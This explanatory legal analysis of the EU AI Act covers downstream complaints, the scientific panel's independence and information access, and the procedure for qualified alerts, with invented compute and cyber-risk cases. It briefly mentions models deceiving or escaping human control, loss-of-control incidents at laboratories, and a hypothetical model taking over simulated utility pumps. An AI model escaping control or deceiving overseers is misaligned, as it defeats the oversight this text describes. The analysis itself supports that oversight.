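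The complaint relies on Article 53(1)(b) because dated letters prove almost every fact needed for that claim. An allegation under Article 55 would need much more evidence. The Act sets no minimum refusal rate, and a rise in harmful answers to pupils does not by itself amount to a systemic risk at Union level. The laboratory might also have a thorough evaluation that the company has never seen. The complaint still includes the test results in its last paragraph, and the AI Office can ask the laboratory for that evaluation.

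The explanation of the change matters more than the updated form. The form has no entry for refusals, so the laboratory could argue that its November documentation is still correct. The laboratory would find it much harder to argue that a company selling to schools understands the model's limitations without knowing that the model now answers harmful requests far more often.

The laboratory could also point out that the 14-day limit comes from the Code, so missing it is not automatically a breach of the Act. The limit still shows what signatories accepted as a reasonable time. If the provider has not signed the Code, the company would have to argue that the silence had lasted too long, and it should send more reminders before filing.

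The laboratory might also argue that Article 53(1)(b) no longer covers the Finnish company, because the duty is owed to providers who "intend to integrate" the model (*AI Act for the Working Programmer*, 2024) and the company has already integrated it. But the same provision requires the laboratory to keep its documentation up to date, which would be of little use if the duty ended at integration. According to PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines also require providers to maintain the documentation throughout the model's lifecycle.

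Poor records can weaken a complaint. Models can answer the same prompt differently on different days, so one screenshot of a bad answer proves little. A complainant needs the date, the model version, the settings and the full answers from before and after the change. A company that starts testing only after it notices a problem has no earlier answers to compare with.

### Contract terms on testing and disclosure

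Model providers' terms commonly forbid customers to seek harmful content or get around safeguards, so sending 500 harmful prompts could breach them even if the company meant only to check its product. The laboratory would then have a lawful reason to suspend the account. The company should read the acceptable use policy, which signatories must provide, and ask for written permission to run safety tests, preferably when it signs the contract.

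Confidentiality terms can also restrict what a complainant sends. Documentation that a company receives under Article 53 is confidential, and its contract may contain a wider secrecy clause. The Finnish company avoids most of the problem by giving only the document's date and what the document is missing. It need not attach the whole document, because the AI Office can demand that from the laboratory.

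A contract clause forbidding all complaints to the AI Office would probably be unenforceable because it would take away a right that the Act grants, but this would depend on national contract law. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive offers some further protection by barring trade secret claims against anyone who discloses a secret to reveal wrongdoing and protect the general public interest. A company that complains mainly to improve its own bargaining position may struggle to show that it acted to protect the public interest.

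### Retaliation and the limits of confidentiality

The commercial risk to a named complainant may deter more complaints than the legal work does. PPC Land calls filing a commercial decision as much as a legal one. No case of a provider punishing a complainant seems to have become public, but the channel is only months old and a company that fears retaliation may never file.

The European Commission's procedural rules give complainants some protection. A provider under investigation can see the file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, a late stage that many complaints will never reach. It then receives the documents those findings mention, with business secrets removed. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts get the full file, and they may not pass it on to the provider. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from them,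 if disclosure would harm the document's sender more than it would help the defence.

Those rules also allow the provider to use the documents only in the same proceedings or in related cases about the AI Act, so it could not rely on them in a separate lawsuit over breach of a confidentiality clause.

A complainant must claim some of this protection itself. Anyone who volunteers documents agrees that the accused provider may get access to them under these rules. If the complainant does not respond when the Commission asks it to identify its business secrets, the Commission may treat the information as not secret. The complainant should therefore mark its secrets at the start and prepare a second version of the complaint without them. It could also ask the Commission to keep its name confidential, though the rules do not say whether a name qualifies.

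Keeping the complainant's identity secret would achieve little in the Finnish case. The laboratory knows who asked about refusals on 24 September and who sent a reminder on 9 October, so if the AI Office then asks about that change, the laboratory can guess the source.

The AI Act does not protect complainants from retaliation, so the laboratory could raise the company's price, remove it from early-access programmes or end the contract with the agreed notice. By contrast, the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, forbids them from stopping or restricting business users who report breaches to the authorities. General competition law may help if the laboratory abuses a dominant position, but a case could take years, and a small supplier to schools could lose its customers within weeks.

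The EU's whistleblower rules protect people who report, so they don't cover a company that files a complaint in its own name. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists whistleblower reports and downstream complaints as separate ways for information to reach the authorities, and links the Whistleblowing Directive only to whistleblower reports.

The directive can still help a company indirectly, because Article 4(4) extends its protection to legal entities that the reporting person owns or works for. Its recitals mention refusal of services and blacklisting as forms of retaliation against such entities. If an engineer at the Finnish company made a protected report herself, the laboratory should not be able to stop serving her employer in response.

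This argument has two weak points. As with the whistleblower tool, it is unclear whether the directive covers a customer's employee. The company would also have to show that the directive applies when the laboratory acted because of the company's complaint rather than the employee's report. The company could answer that the person who signs the complaint is also a reporting person, but that argument is untested, and a company should not rely on it to protect its only product.

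Practical precautions are more dependable. The company can keep a second model ready and negotiate a long notice period before any dispute begins. It can also look for other customers with the same problem who could file similar complaints, though each company must describe its own facts. If five companies complain in the same week, the laboratory loses more by cutting them all off, and the AI Office can see that the laboratory's silence was not an isolated mistake.

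### Complaints against competitors

A company may also complain to harm a rival, since many downstream providers compete with their supplier. A firm that sells a coding assistant built on a laboratory's model, for example, may compete with the laboratory's own coding assistant for every sale. PPC Land observes that a complaint is the cheapest way to start an expensive process. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

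No abuse of the channel has come to light so far, and some of its rules make abuse less attractive. The complainant must sign its name and give reasons, and the AI Office decides whether the case is worth pursuing. Under the procedural rules, only the accused provider gets access to the file, so a rival cannot use a complaint to obtain its secrets. If the Commission opens proceedings because of the complaint and later intends to close them, the complainant may express its views first, but it still has no right to read the file.

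These rules do not stop a complainant from announcing its complaint to the press. The Commission's promise of confidentiality binds only the Commission. Press coverage can worry a laboratory's customers even if the AI Office later takes no action. The Act sets no specific penalty for a misleading complaint by a downstream provider, so a laboratory would have to rely on national law on defamation or unfair competition.

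A commercial motive is still a poor reason to reject a complaint. Competitors often understand a model better than ordinary customers and can afford careful tests. If a laboratory left its customers without documentation for months, the breach is the same whether a rival or a school supplier proves it. The AI Office should look harder at a rival's choice of facts, for instance by asking for every test it ran, not only the results it attached.

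## The scientific panel: members, independence and access to information

A downstream company may decide not to report a breach because its product depends on the model provider. Members of the scientific panel should not face that pressure, since Article 68 requires them to be independent of every AI provider. They also have to understand the most advanced models, and many people learned about these models by working for or with the companies that build them.

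### How the Commission chose the members

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, limits the panel to 60 members, whom the Commission selects after a public call. The first call ran from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The University of Hamburg (2026), whose professor Judith Simon was selected for the panel, reports that more than 1,000 people applied.

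Under the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), applicants needed a PhD or equivalent experience, a scientific record on AI or its impacts, and expertise in at least one of eight areas:

- evaluating what models can do and how they affect people;
- methods of risk assessment;
- technical safeguards, such as filters and safety training;
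- misuse, including biological weapons and mass manipulation;
- cyberattacks carried out with models;
- the providers' own security, including theft of model weights;
- risks from a model's own behaviour, such as deception or loss of control;
- measuring the computing power used in training.

The regulation also allowed the Commission to seek specialists in fields such as medicine or policing, but the Commission focused this call on general-purpose models because the rules for them were about to apply.

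The European Commission says the members it appointed in June 2026 cover all eight areas. Most work at universities, and the rest work in public-sector, independent research or civil society organisations. ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers, counts ten panel members among its affiliates. The panel includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson, the legal scholar Michèle Finck and Simon, who works on the ethics of technology.

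Members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. If a member leaves early, the Commission normally picks a replacement from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a seat. The Commission appoints a chair and a vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge as chair and Nicolas Moës from Belgium as vice-chair.

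### Quotas and expertise

The regulation requires at least one and at most three members from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU. At least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of 60 members, must be nationals of these 30 countries. The Commission can leave out a country that has no qualified applicant, or if including one would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. It must prefer the underrepresented gender when candidates are equally qualified.

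In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, criticised the national quotas before the Commission had announced any members. He wrote that national governments, whose approval the regulation needed, had pressed for the quotas. He doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus each had an expert ready for the job, and urged the Commission to use the exception. He wanted the panel to include external testers of frontier models and people in their twenties and thirties. He thought earlier EU expert groups had too many generalists.

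Geographic balance also has practical benefits. National authorities can ask the panel for help with supervising AI systems, and the AI Office must then consider whether all member states have effective access to experts. A model's safeguards may also work less well in Estonian than in English, which an Estonian researcher is more likely to notice. Without quotas, the Commission might have drawn most of the panel from a few institutions whose staff already know one another. Even with quotas, three current and two former members of a single research centre sit on the panel, including the panel's chair, according to the University of Cambridge.

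Of the 60 members, 49 are nationals of the 30 countries, one more than the minimum. Liechtenstein is the only one of the 30 without a member. The other 11 members are from Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States. Zenner and the European Commission, in its announcement of the call, both counted Switzerland towards the four-fifths, but it does not count under the regulation because it is outside the EEA.

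The list also includes the kind of evaluators Zenner wanted. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR, which both test frontier models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Mantas Mazeika, one of Lithuania's two members, is a research scientist at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, according to CAIS's *Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

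The national minimum probably excluded less expertise than Zenner feared, because it depends on nationality, not on where people work. The Italian news site Key4biz reports in *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI* that only one of the three Italian members lives and works in Italy, while the others are at Oxford and Cambridge. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany announced the appointments of three members from Egypt, Ukraine and China, who count as outsiders under the nationality rule. Counting by nationality also weakens the case for the quotas, since an Italian who has spent years in Oxford may know little about how Italian authorities work.

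The upper limit of three experts per country may have reduced the panel's expertise more. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden reached it, so the Commission may have rejected a fourth German or French applicant who knew more about frontier models than some it accepted. Outsiders cannot check this, because the regulation does not require the Commission to publish the reserve list.

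Zenner's worry about generalists has some basis. Iceland's only member, Halldóra Mogensen, is a former member of parliament, and Slovenia's, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, is an engineering professor who served as digital minister. Their experience suits questions about society and regulation better than technical tests of frontier models. More than half of the members must approve an alert, so specialists will have to explain their evidence to colleagues from other fields.

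### Independence from providers

Article 10 of the regulation bars members from being employed by an AI provider during their term, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The call was stricter, excluding any contractual relationship with a provider. Read literally, that would exclude anyone who pays for ChatGPT. It might also exclude many professors, because a university that offers its students a chatbot under its own name can be a provider of an AI system. The Commission appointed mostly academics, so it evidently asks whether a tie could affect a member's judgement.

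Independence is difficult to judge for people who test frontier models, since they often need the provider's cooperation, especially before a model is released. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* reported in March 2026 that METR had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. The Commission had also hired METR, along with the evaluation company EquiStamp and the research organisation Epoch AI, to help it watch for models that escape human control.

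When an evaluator works with a laboratory, any contract is usually between the two organisations, so a panel member employed by the evaluator has no contract with the laboratory, and Article 10 does not clearly apply. The member's employer may still need the laboratory's goodwill to get access to its next model.

Article 10 does not cover past employment either. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI until 2024 and Jacob Hilton until 2023, and both can serve on the panel.

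The declarations of interest should reveal such ties. The Commission publishes them with the members' biographies on its web page about the panel. The form covers jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research support from the past five years, so Brundage and Hilton had to include their time at OpenAI. Research support includes non-monetary help to a member's institution, which should cover free use of a model. Members must also declare relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children, and current investments of more than €10,000 in any one company with an interest in the panel's field. Investments matter for former employees of AI companies, who often received part of their pay in shares.

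Declarants do not have to state on the form how large a tie is. For research support, the form covers the activity, the dates, the supporter's name and a description, but not the amount. An institute that gets 2% of its budget from a laboratory could therefore file almost the same declaration as one that gets 60%.

A declared interest does not automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission finds a conflict, it can refuse the appointment or restrict the member's role, for example by excluding them from drafting an opinion or from a vote. The secretariat must publish the declarations, but the regulation does not require it to publish the restrictions. If a member with ties to Anthropic votes on an alert about one of its models, the public can see the ties but may not know whether the Commission reviewed them.

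The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, had asked for a stricter approach. Its 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, argued that conflicts of interest must be eliminated because they cannot be managed. ICCL claimed that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It suggested that experts with conflicts could instead join the Act's advisory forum, a separate body that includes industry. It also warned that providers could challenge decisions in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited a drug company that had won such a case in March 2024.

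Zenner considered ties to industry acceptable as long as enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group. This seems the better approach for a panel that judges frontier models, because without experienced evaluators it would depend heavily on what providers publish about their own models. But the impartiality of the whole group helps little when a few specialists prepare a case about one company, so the Commission has to check for conflicts before each task. Under the regulation, possible conflicts are among the factors the Commission considers when it assigns members.

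The AI Office is working on a more detailed test for the external evaluators who examine systemic-risk models. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October 2026, describes a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including financial and managerial independence from the provider. Applying the same scores to panel members' employers would cover the ties between organisations that Article 10 largely misses.

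### Independence from the AI Office

The panel is less independent of the AI Office than of the providers. The office runs the panel's secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat manages conflicts of interest and proposes the panel's rules of procedure, which the panel can adopt only with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission also decides whether members get a second term.

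Article 68(4), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, forbids panel members to seek or take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. The Commission cannot stop members from looking into a model it considers safe. But members who think the AI Office has overlooked a risk will still depend on its staff for much of the practical work, and often for information.

### What the panel can find out

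Members can learn about a model in four main ways.

| Source of information | Who can start it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own research | Any member | Mostly what outsiders can see |
| Hearing with stakeholders | Three members, through the chair | Nobody has to attend, and the conclusions are public |
| Request for information to a provider | A rapporteur with the support of one third of the panel | The AI Office may refuse, and at most three members see the answer |
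| Evaluation of a model on the Commission's behalf | The Commission | The panel cannot order one |

Members don't need permission to do their own research. They can test released models and read published safety reports, but the regulation doesn't exempt them from providers' terms of use. Members who test models before release know more, but evaluators often sign confidentiality agreements with the provider, so a member might know that a model has a dangerous ability and be unable to tell the rest of the panel.

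The chair may ask the secretariat to organise a hearing if at least three members request one. Independent researchers, who have no formal channel for complaints about models, could explain their findings to the panel there. The whistleblower tool would be better for a laboratory's own employees, because the Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions. The publicity may also alert the provider before the panel has finished its work.

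### Requesting information from a provider

The panel can obtain a provider's internal documents only through the Commission. The procedure has six steps:

1. The Commission, after consulting the chair, appoints a member as rapporteur to lead a task, with two other members as contributors.
2. The rapporteur drafts a request. It must explain why the task is impossible without the information and why the request asks for no more than the task needs.
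3. At least one third of the members, 20 on a full panel, authorise the rapporteur to submit it.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it asks for more details, the two weeks start only once it has them.
5. If the office agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which sends the request to the provider. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons.
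6. Before seeing the answer, the rapporteur declares that she will use it only for the stated purpose and describes how she will keep it safe. The office can still deny access if it foresees a security or confidentiality risk.

Members who suspect a problem themselves can start preparing an alert at any time, but they may be unable to get the information they need. Only a rapporteur can request information, and members cannot appoint one. Under the regulation, the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur for each task, but it has no deadline for doing so. A group of members would therefore have to ask the Commission for a rapporteur and then the AI Office for the documents.

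The regulation also leaves some doubt about whether requests for information can support an alert. It allows hearings for tasks under Articles 68(3) and 90, but requests for information only for tasks under Article 68(3). The better reading is that they can, because Article 68(3) lists alerting the AI Office among the panel's tasks.

Requests for information have to be narrow. Suppose a member finds that a released model gives accurate advice on growing a dangerous pathogen, and she becomes rapporteur. She cannot tell whether the laboratory tested for this before release. A request for all its safety documents would probably fail as disproportionate. A request for only the methods and results of its biological tests on that version would have a better chance. Because she has to describe documents she has never seen, she should first check the laboratory's published safety report for tests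 whose full results it withheld.

If a request succeeds, only the rapporteur and the contributors get access to the provider's documents, and only for a limited time. Most members would therefore have to vote on an alert without having read them. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but the other members have to trust the judgement of three colleagues, which makes the independence of those three even more important.

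The regulation sets out no procedure for panel members to see documents that the AI Office already holds, such as serious-incident reports. The office could share them with members who are working on a task for it, but a member following up her own suspicion has no right to see them. She could spend weeks documenting an incident that the laboratory has already reported.

The AI Office must regularly report to the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented, on the requests it has received and how it decided them. National governments would therefore learn of repeated refusals, though the public might not.

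The panel can also contribute to the AI Office's own requests. In autumn 2026 it supplied questions for requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Contributing in this way requires neither a rapporteur nor the support of 20 members. But the office decides which questions to send, and the regulation does not guarantee that members will see the answers.

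### Confidentiality and pay

Every member signs a declaration of confidentiality and must follow the EU's rules on classified information. Members also have the same duty of professional secrecy as EU officials, which continues after members leave the panel. The Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks these rules. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

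Members must keep confidential what they learn through the panel. They remain free to publish their own findings, though the two may be hard to keep apart. A rapporteur who reads about a weakness in a laboratory's internal test results and later publishes a paper on it would need records to show that she found it independently. Some specialists may prefer not to become rapporteurs for this reason.

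The Commission pays members only for work as rapporteur or contributor on tasks that the AI Office has requested. For other panel activities, it reimburses travel and sometimes living expenses. Members who prepare an alert on their own initiative are therefore unpaid for that work, which they usually do alongside a full-time job.

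## Preparing and adopting a qualified alert

Any member of the scientific panel can start work on a qualified alert, but only a majority of the panel can issue one. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the AI Office expected to act on alerts from August 2025, a year before its full powers over model providers took effect. The European Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

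### The two grounds

Article 90(1) appears in the European Commission's *Article 90*, a page in its online edition of the Act. It allows the panel to alert the AI Office when it has "reason to suspect" either of the following:

- a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a), the risk ground);
- a general-purpose model meets the conditions of Article 51 for the systemic-risk class (point (b), the classification ground).

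Neither ground for an alert mentions a breach of the Act. An alert must give facts and reasons but, unlike a downstream complaint, doesn't have to allege a breach. The panel can therefore warn about a model whose provider ran every required test but missed a risk, and it doesn't have to find out what happened inside the company first.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but the alert must also be "duly reasoned", so a hunch is not enough. A member who reads only that a laboratory has bought thousands of chips has no reason to suspect that any particular model has crossed the compute threshold. If the laboratory's technical report also gives a model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, she can estimate the training compute and may well have reason to suspect that the model has crossed the threshold.

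The Act does not define "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a risk can exist before any harm has occurred. "Concrete" and "identifiable" presumably exclude general worries about AI, so the panel should be able to name the model, the harm and how the model could cause it. "At Union level" probably means that the harm could affect several member states, or one so badly that the others are affected too.

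It is less clear whether the risk ground covers models outside the systemic-risk class. Article 90(1)(a) refers to any general-purpose model, but the article's title refers to "systemic risks", and Article 90(3) requires the alert to give the contact point of the provider of the model "with systemic risk". If alerts could cover only models already in the class, the classification ground would be almost pointless, because its main use is to find models missing from the class. The wording of Article 90(3) is therefore more likely a drafting slip.

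### How other articles treat each ground

Three other provisions mention qualified alerts, and they do not treat the two grounds alike.

| Provision | What it allows | Alerts it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(1)(b) | The Commission decides that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models | Any qualified alert |
| Article 52(4) | The Commission designates a model as presenting systemic risks, using the criteria in Annex XIII | Alerts on the risk ground |
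| Article 92(1)(b) | The AI Office evaluates a systemic-risk model to investigate its risks | Alerts on the risk ground, "in particular" |

The reference in Article 52(4), as given in the European Commission's *Article 52*, is odd. One would expect designation to follow an alert that a model belongs in the class, but the article refers to the other ground. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* also fits poorly with this reference, because it describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that should possibly be classified.

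A mistake in the cross-reference seems the simpler explanation, though the text may be defensible as written. Under Article 51(1), reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 51*, a model with high-impact capabilities belongs to the class by law, while a model with equivalent capabilities or impact needs a Commission decision. The classification ground might therefore cover only models that already have high-impact capabilities, and the risk ground those that the Commission has to designate. But Article 90(1)(b) refers to the "conditions" of Article 51 in the plural, and artificialintelligenceact.eu takes it to include both.

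The mistake should rarely matter. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, so it can use the facts in a classification alert whatever Article 52(4) says about alerts. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, it may also designate a model with systemic risks if it learns of one it was not notified about. The words "in particular" in the European Commission's *Article 92* leave room for evaluations without a risk alert, but only of models in the systemic-risk class. A provider that challenges its designation in court could still raise the mistake. The panel can avoid that argument by relying on both grounds when the facts support both.

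### From suspicion to transmission

The European Commission's 2025 regulation on the panel sets out most of the procedure:

1. One or more members decide to prepare an alert. They can do so "at any time", without the Commission's permission and without a minimum number of supporters.
2. They gather evidence from their own tests, published work or a hearing. For a provider's internal documents they have to go through the formal request procedure.
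3. They draft the alert. It must contain the provider's point of contact, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and any other information the panel considers relevant.
4. The panel votes. At least a simple majority of its members must approve, which means 31 of 60.
5. The panel sends the alert and its evidence to the AI Office through a secure interface.

For a provider outside the EU, the natural point of contact is its authorised representative. If the provider has failed to appoint one, the panel can give the provider's own address and mention the failure among the facts.

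The draft should also name a member who will answer questions. The regulation allows the AI Office to ask "the requesting member" for more information before it decides what to do, and the alert does not count as complete until the answer arrives. The phrase "the requesting member" seems to come from the rules on requests for information, where a rapporteur signs the request. An alert comes from the whole panel, so without a named contact the office could end up sending its question to 60 people and waiting for one of them to reply.

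Article 18 requires the interface to have functions for sending, withdrawing, correcting, modifying and closing alerts. The closing function is presumably for the AI Office, which has to close an alert if it decides to take no measures. The regulation does not specify who may withdraw or change an alert after the vote. Correcting a typing error should not need a second vote, but replacing the main evidence should, because members might not have approved the new version.

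### Voting and the rules of procedure

The required majority is of all members, so absences and abstentions have the same effect as votes against. If members leave and the Commission has not yet replaced them, the number of votes needed falls. A panel of 55, for example, would need 28 votes.

The panel may add more specific procedures for alerts in its rules of procedure. Since Article 18 requires "at least" a simple majority, those rules could arguably raise the threshold but could not lower it. They must also cover voting by silence procedure, in which the panel circulates a text with a deadline and treats members who do not object as agreeing.

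Counting silence as agreement could make it much easier to reach 31 votes. Article 8 provides for this procedure and does not exclude alerts from it. But a recital justifies the majority rule by the consequences an alert can have for a provider, which suggests that at least half the members should actually consider the evidence. A provider could use that argument in court to challenge any action the Commission then took. A short written vote in which members have to say yes would be safer.

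The panel's rules of procedure have to be public. The European Commission's web page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, lists the members and their declarations but no rules, and the panel does not appear to have published any since. By comparison, the Act's advisory forum adopted its rules on 16 November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Until the scientific panel's rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether it could adopt an alert by email within days or would have to wait for a meeting.

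### Whether the public learns of an alert

The regulation does not clearly require anyone to publish an alert. Article 12 lists what the secretariat must publish, and the only listed items that could include an alert are the "opinions or recommendations" that the panel provides in its tasks under Article 68(3). Alerting the AI Office is one of those tasks, so one could call an alert an opinion. But the regulation uses the term "qualified alert" wherever it refers to one, and it requires a secure channel for sending them. The better reading is that the secretariat is allowed to keep an alert confidential.

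Keeping alerts confidential makes sense because an alert may describe how to misuse a model before the provider has fixed the weakness, and it may turn out to be wrong. But confidentiality also means that nobody outside can check whether the panel is issuing alerts or how the AI Office deals with them. The secretariat could partly address this by publishing a yearly count of alerts and their outcomes, without naming the models.

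In late November 2026, the European Commission reported on the panel's second regular meeting and its questions for OpenAI and Anthropic, but did not mention any alert. The panel had probably not issued one by then, but the omission is weak evidence because the Commission would have had no duty to announce an alert.

The AI Office must inform the European Artificial Intelligence Board before it uses its powers, so officials from all the member states will know about any alert that leads to action.

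### A worked classification case

In this invented example, a laboratory outside the EU releases a language model with downloadable weights. It has not notified the Commission that the model has reached the threshold of 10^25 operations. A panel member wants to find out whether it should have.

The model has 400 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 50 billion, for any given piece of text. According to the laboratory's technical report, it was trained on 30 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text.

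For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter. About two go into the model's prediction, and about four into working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. The main training run therefore used about:

6 × (50 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) = 9.0 × 10^24 operations

That is 10% below the threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters would have given 7.2 × 10^25, far above it, so a member who overlooks the model's design could wrongly accuse the laboratory of failing to notice that it had crossed the threshold.

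Under Recital 111 of the Act, the total also includes computation beyond the main run that is intended to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The technical report mentions both but gives no figures. If they added 20% to the main run's computation, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25, which is 8% above the threshold. The total would reach the threshold if they added about 11%.

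The member can check whether 11% is plausible. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, since the model only makes predictions. If the laboratory used a model of the same size to write 10 trillion tokens of synthetic training data, that alone would add 1.0 × 10^24 operations and reach the threshold. Writing 2 trillion tokens would add 2%, and most of the remaining 9% would have to come from fine-tuning and other later training.

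A small error in the token count matters just as much. The table gives the total in units of 10^24 operations, so any value above 10 exceeds the threshold.

| Training tokens | 10% added | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 trillion | 8.9 | 9.7 | 11.3 |
| 30 trillion | 9.9 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| 33 trillion | 10.9 | 11.9 | 13.9 |

A second method is to estimate the computation from the hardware. Suppose one of the laboratory's engineers said in a talk that the main run took 30 days on 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the chips would have performed 2.6 × 10^25 operations, but chips in large training runs usually run well below full speed. At 35% of full speed, the total is 9.1 × 10^24, close to the first estimate. At 40%, it is 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold even before counting any later training. The two methods give consistent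 estimates, but they do not establish whether the computation exceeded the threshold.

This should still be enough for an alert, because the panel only has to suspect that the model meets the conditions. The central part could read:

> The panel has reason to suspect that the model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a). From the model's weights and the laboratory's technical report, the panel estimates that the main training run used about 9.0 × 10^24 operations. The laboratory also used synthetic data and further training but has not published how much computation they required. If they added more than about 11%, the total exceeds 10^25 operations. The panel considers 20% plausible but cannot confirm it. The laboratory can settle the question with its training records.

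A good alert would report the model's compute and compare its results on difficult tests with those of models already in the class. The comparison matters because the laboratory may contest the compute-based presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes. If the results are similar, the laboratory will find the presumption hard to rebut.

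The same results would help if the true total were 9.7 × 10^24. The European Commission accepts that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks, for example through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through many steps. Annex XIII also presumes a high impact on the internal market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This number is hard to establish for a downloadable model, because people can run it on their own machines without registering with the laboratory.

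### A risk case

A risk alert needs a different kind of evidence. Suppose a provider sells access to a coding model already classified as having systemic risk. The provider has tested the model, reported the results to the AI Office and put safeguards in place. Two panel members connect the model to a freely available program that lets it run commands on its own. In a sealed environment, they test it against a copy of the remote-control software that many water utilities use. The model takes control of the simulated pumps in 14 of 20 attempts. The provider's previous model succeeded in 1 of 20.

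The alert would have to make several things plausible:

- **The ability is real.** The members need the model version, the settings, the full logs and a second team that gets similar results.
- **The model makes the difference.** If a person without training could do the same with existing hacking tools, the risk does not come from this model. A comparison group that works without the model would help to show this.
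- **People can get at the ability.** The safeguards must fail for ordinary customers, so the members should use a normal account and describe how much effort it took.
- **The harm could reach Union level.** A list of the member states whose utilities use the software would do more here than another 20 test runs.

Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists autonomy, access to tools, how a provider releases a model and whether its safeguards can be removed among the factors that influence systemic risk. It cites Anthropic's decision to limit its Claude Mythos model to vetted partners, partly to reduce misuse. The 14 successes would support a much weaker alert if only a few vetted security companies could use the model.

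The panel members need to repeat the test shortly before the vote, because the provider may have changed its safeguards since the test was last run. They do not have to show that a utility has been attacked or that the provider was careless.

The regulation does not require the panel to hear from the provider before adopting an alert. Contacting the provider could reveal a mistake in the test or lead to a quick fix, but members might prefer to delay contact if they suspect the provider would block their test without fixing the weakness.

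They also have to decide how much to tell their colleagues. Sending working attack instructions to 60 people would create a risk of its own. If the instructions go into an annex that only a few specialists read, most members will vote on a summary.

### Arguments over the majority rule

The regulation justifies the majority rule by an alert's "relevance and possible implications" for the provider. An alert names one provider and can lead to tests of its model or to heavier duties, and it could worry the provider's customers if news of it leaked. Without a high threshold, a few members with unusual views about AI risk or an undeclared tie to a rival could expose a provider to these consequences. The rule also makes alerts more credible, because the AI Office will find it hard to dismiss a warning that more than half the panel has approved, including members who work in different fields from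 those who wrote it.

The main objection to requiring 31 members for an alert is that an alert imposes nothing on the provider. The AI Office examines every alert and decides whether to act, which already protects the provider from weak ones. The regulation's thresholds also look reversed. Twenty members can ask the office to demand internal documents from a company, which is a real burden if the office agrees, but it takes 31 to tell the office that a model may be dangerous.

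The rule also delays the alert. If the two members in the risk case confirm their result on a Monday and finish the draft that Friday, a one-week written vote ends 11 days after the confirmation. The AI Office then has two weeks, so it may not decide until day 25. The Code of Practice gives providers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Unlike that report, an alert can come before the disruption, but only if the panel is quick enough. The delay could be much longer if the panel voted only at meetings. Its special meeting on 9 October 2026 and its regular meeting on 23 November were 45 days apart.

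The majority rule seems reasonable for classification alerts, since a few weeks will seldom change much for a model that has been on the market for months. It is harder to defend for urgent risks. The Commission could amend the regulation to let, say, ten members send a provisional risk alert, which would lapse unless a majority confirmed it within two weeks. The panel cannot introduce this itself because its rules of procedure cannot override Article 18, but it could adopt a three-day written vote for urgent cases if the secretariat agrees.

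### How an alert can stall

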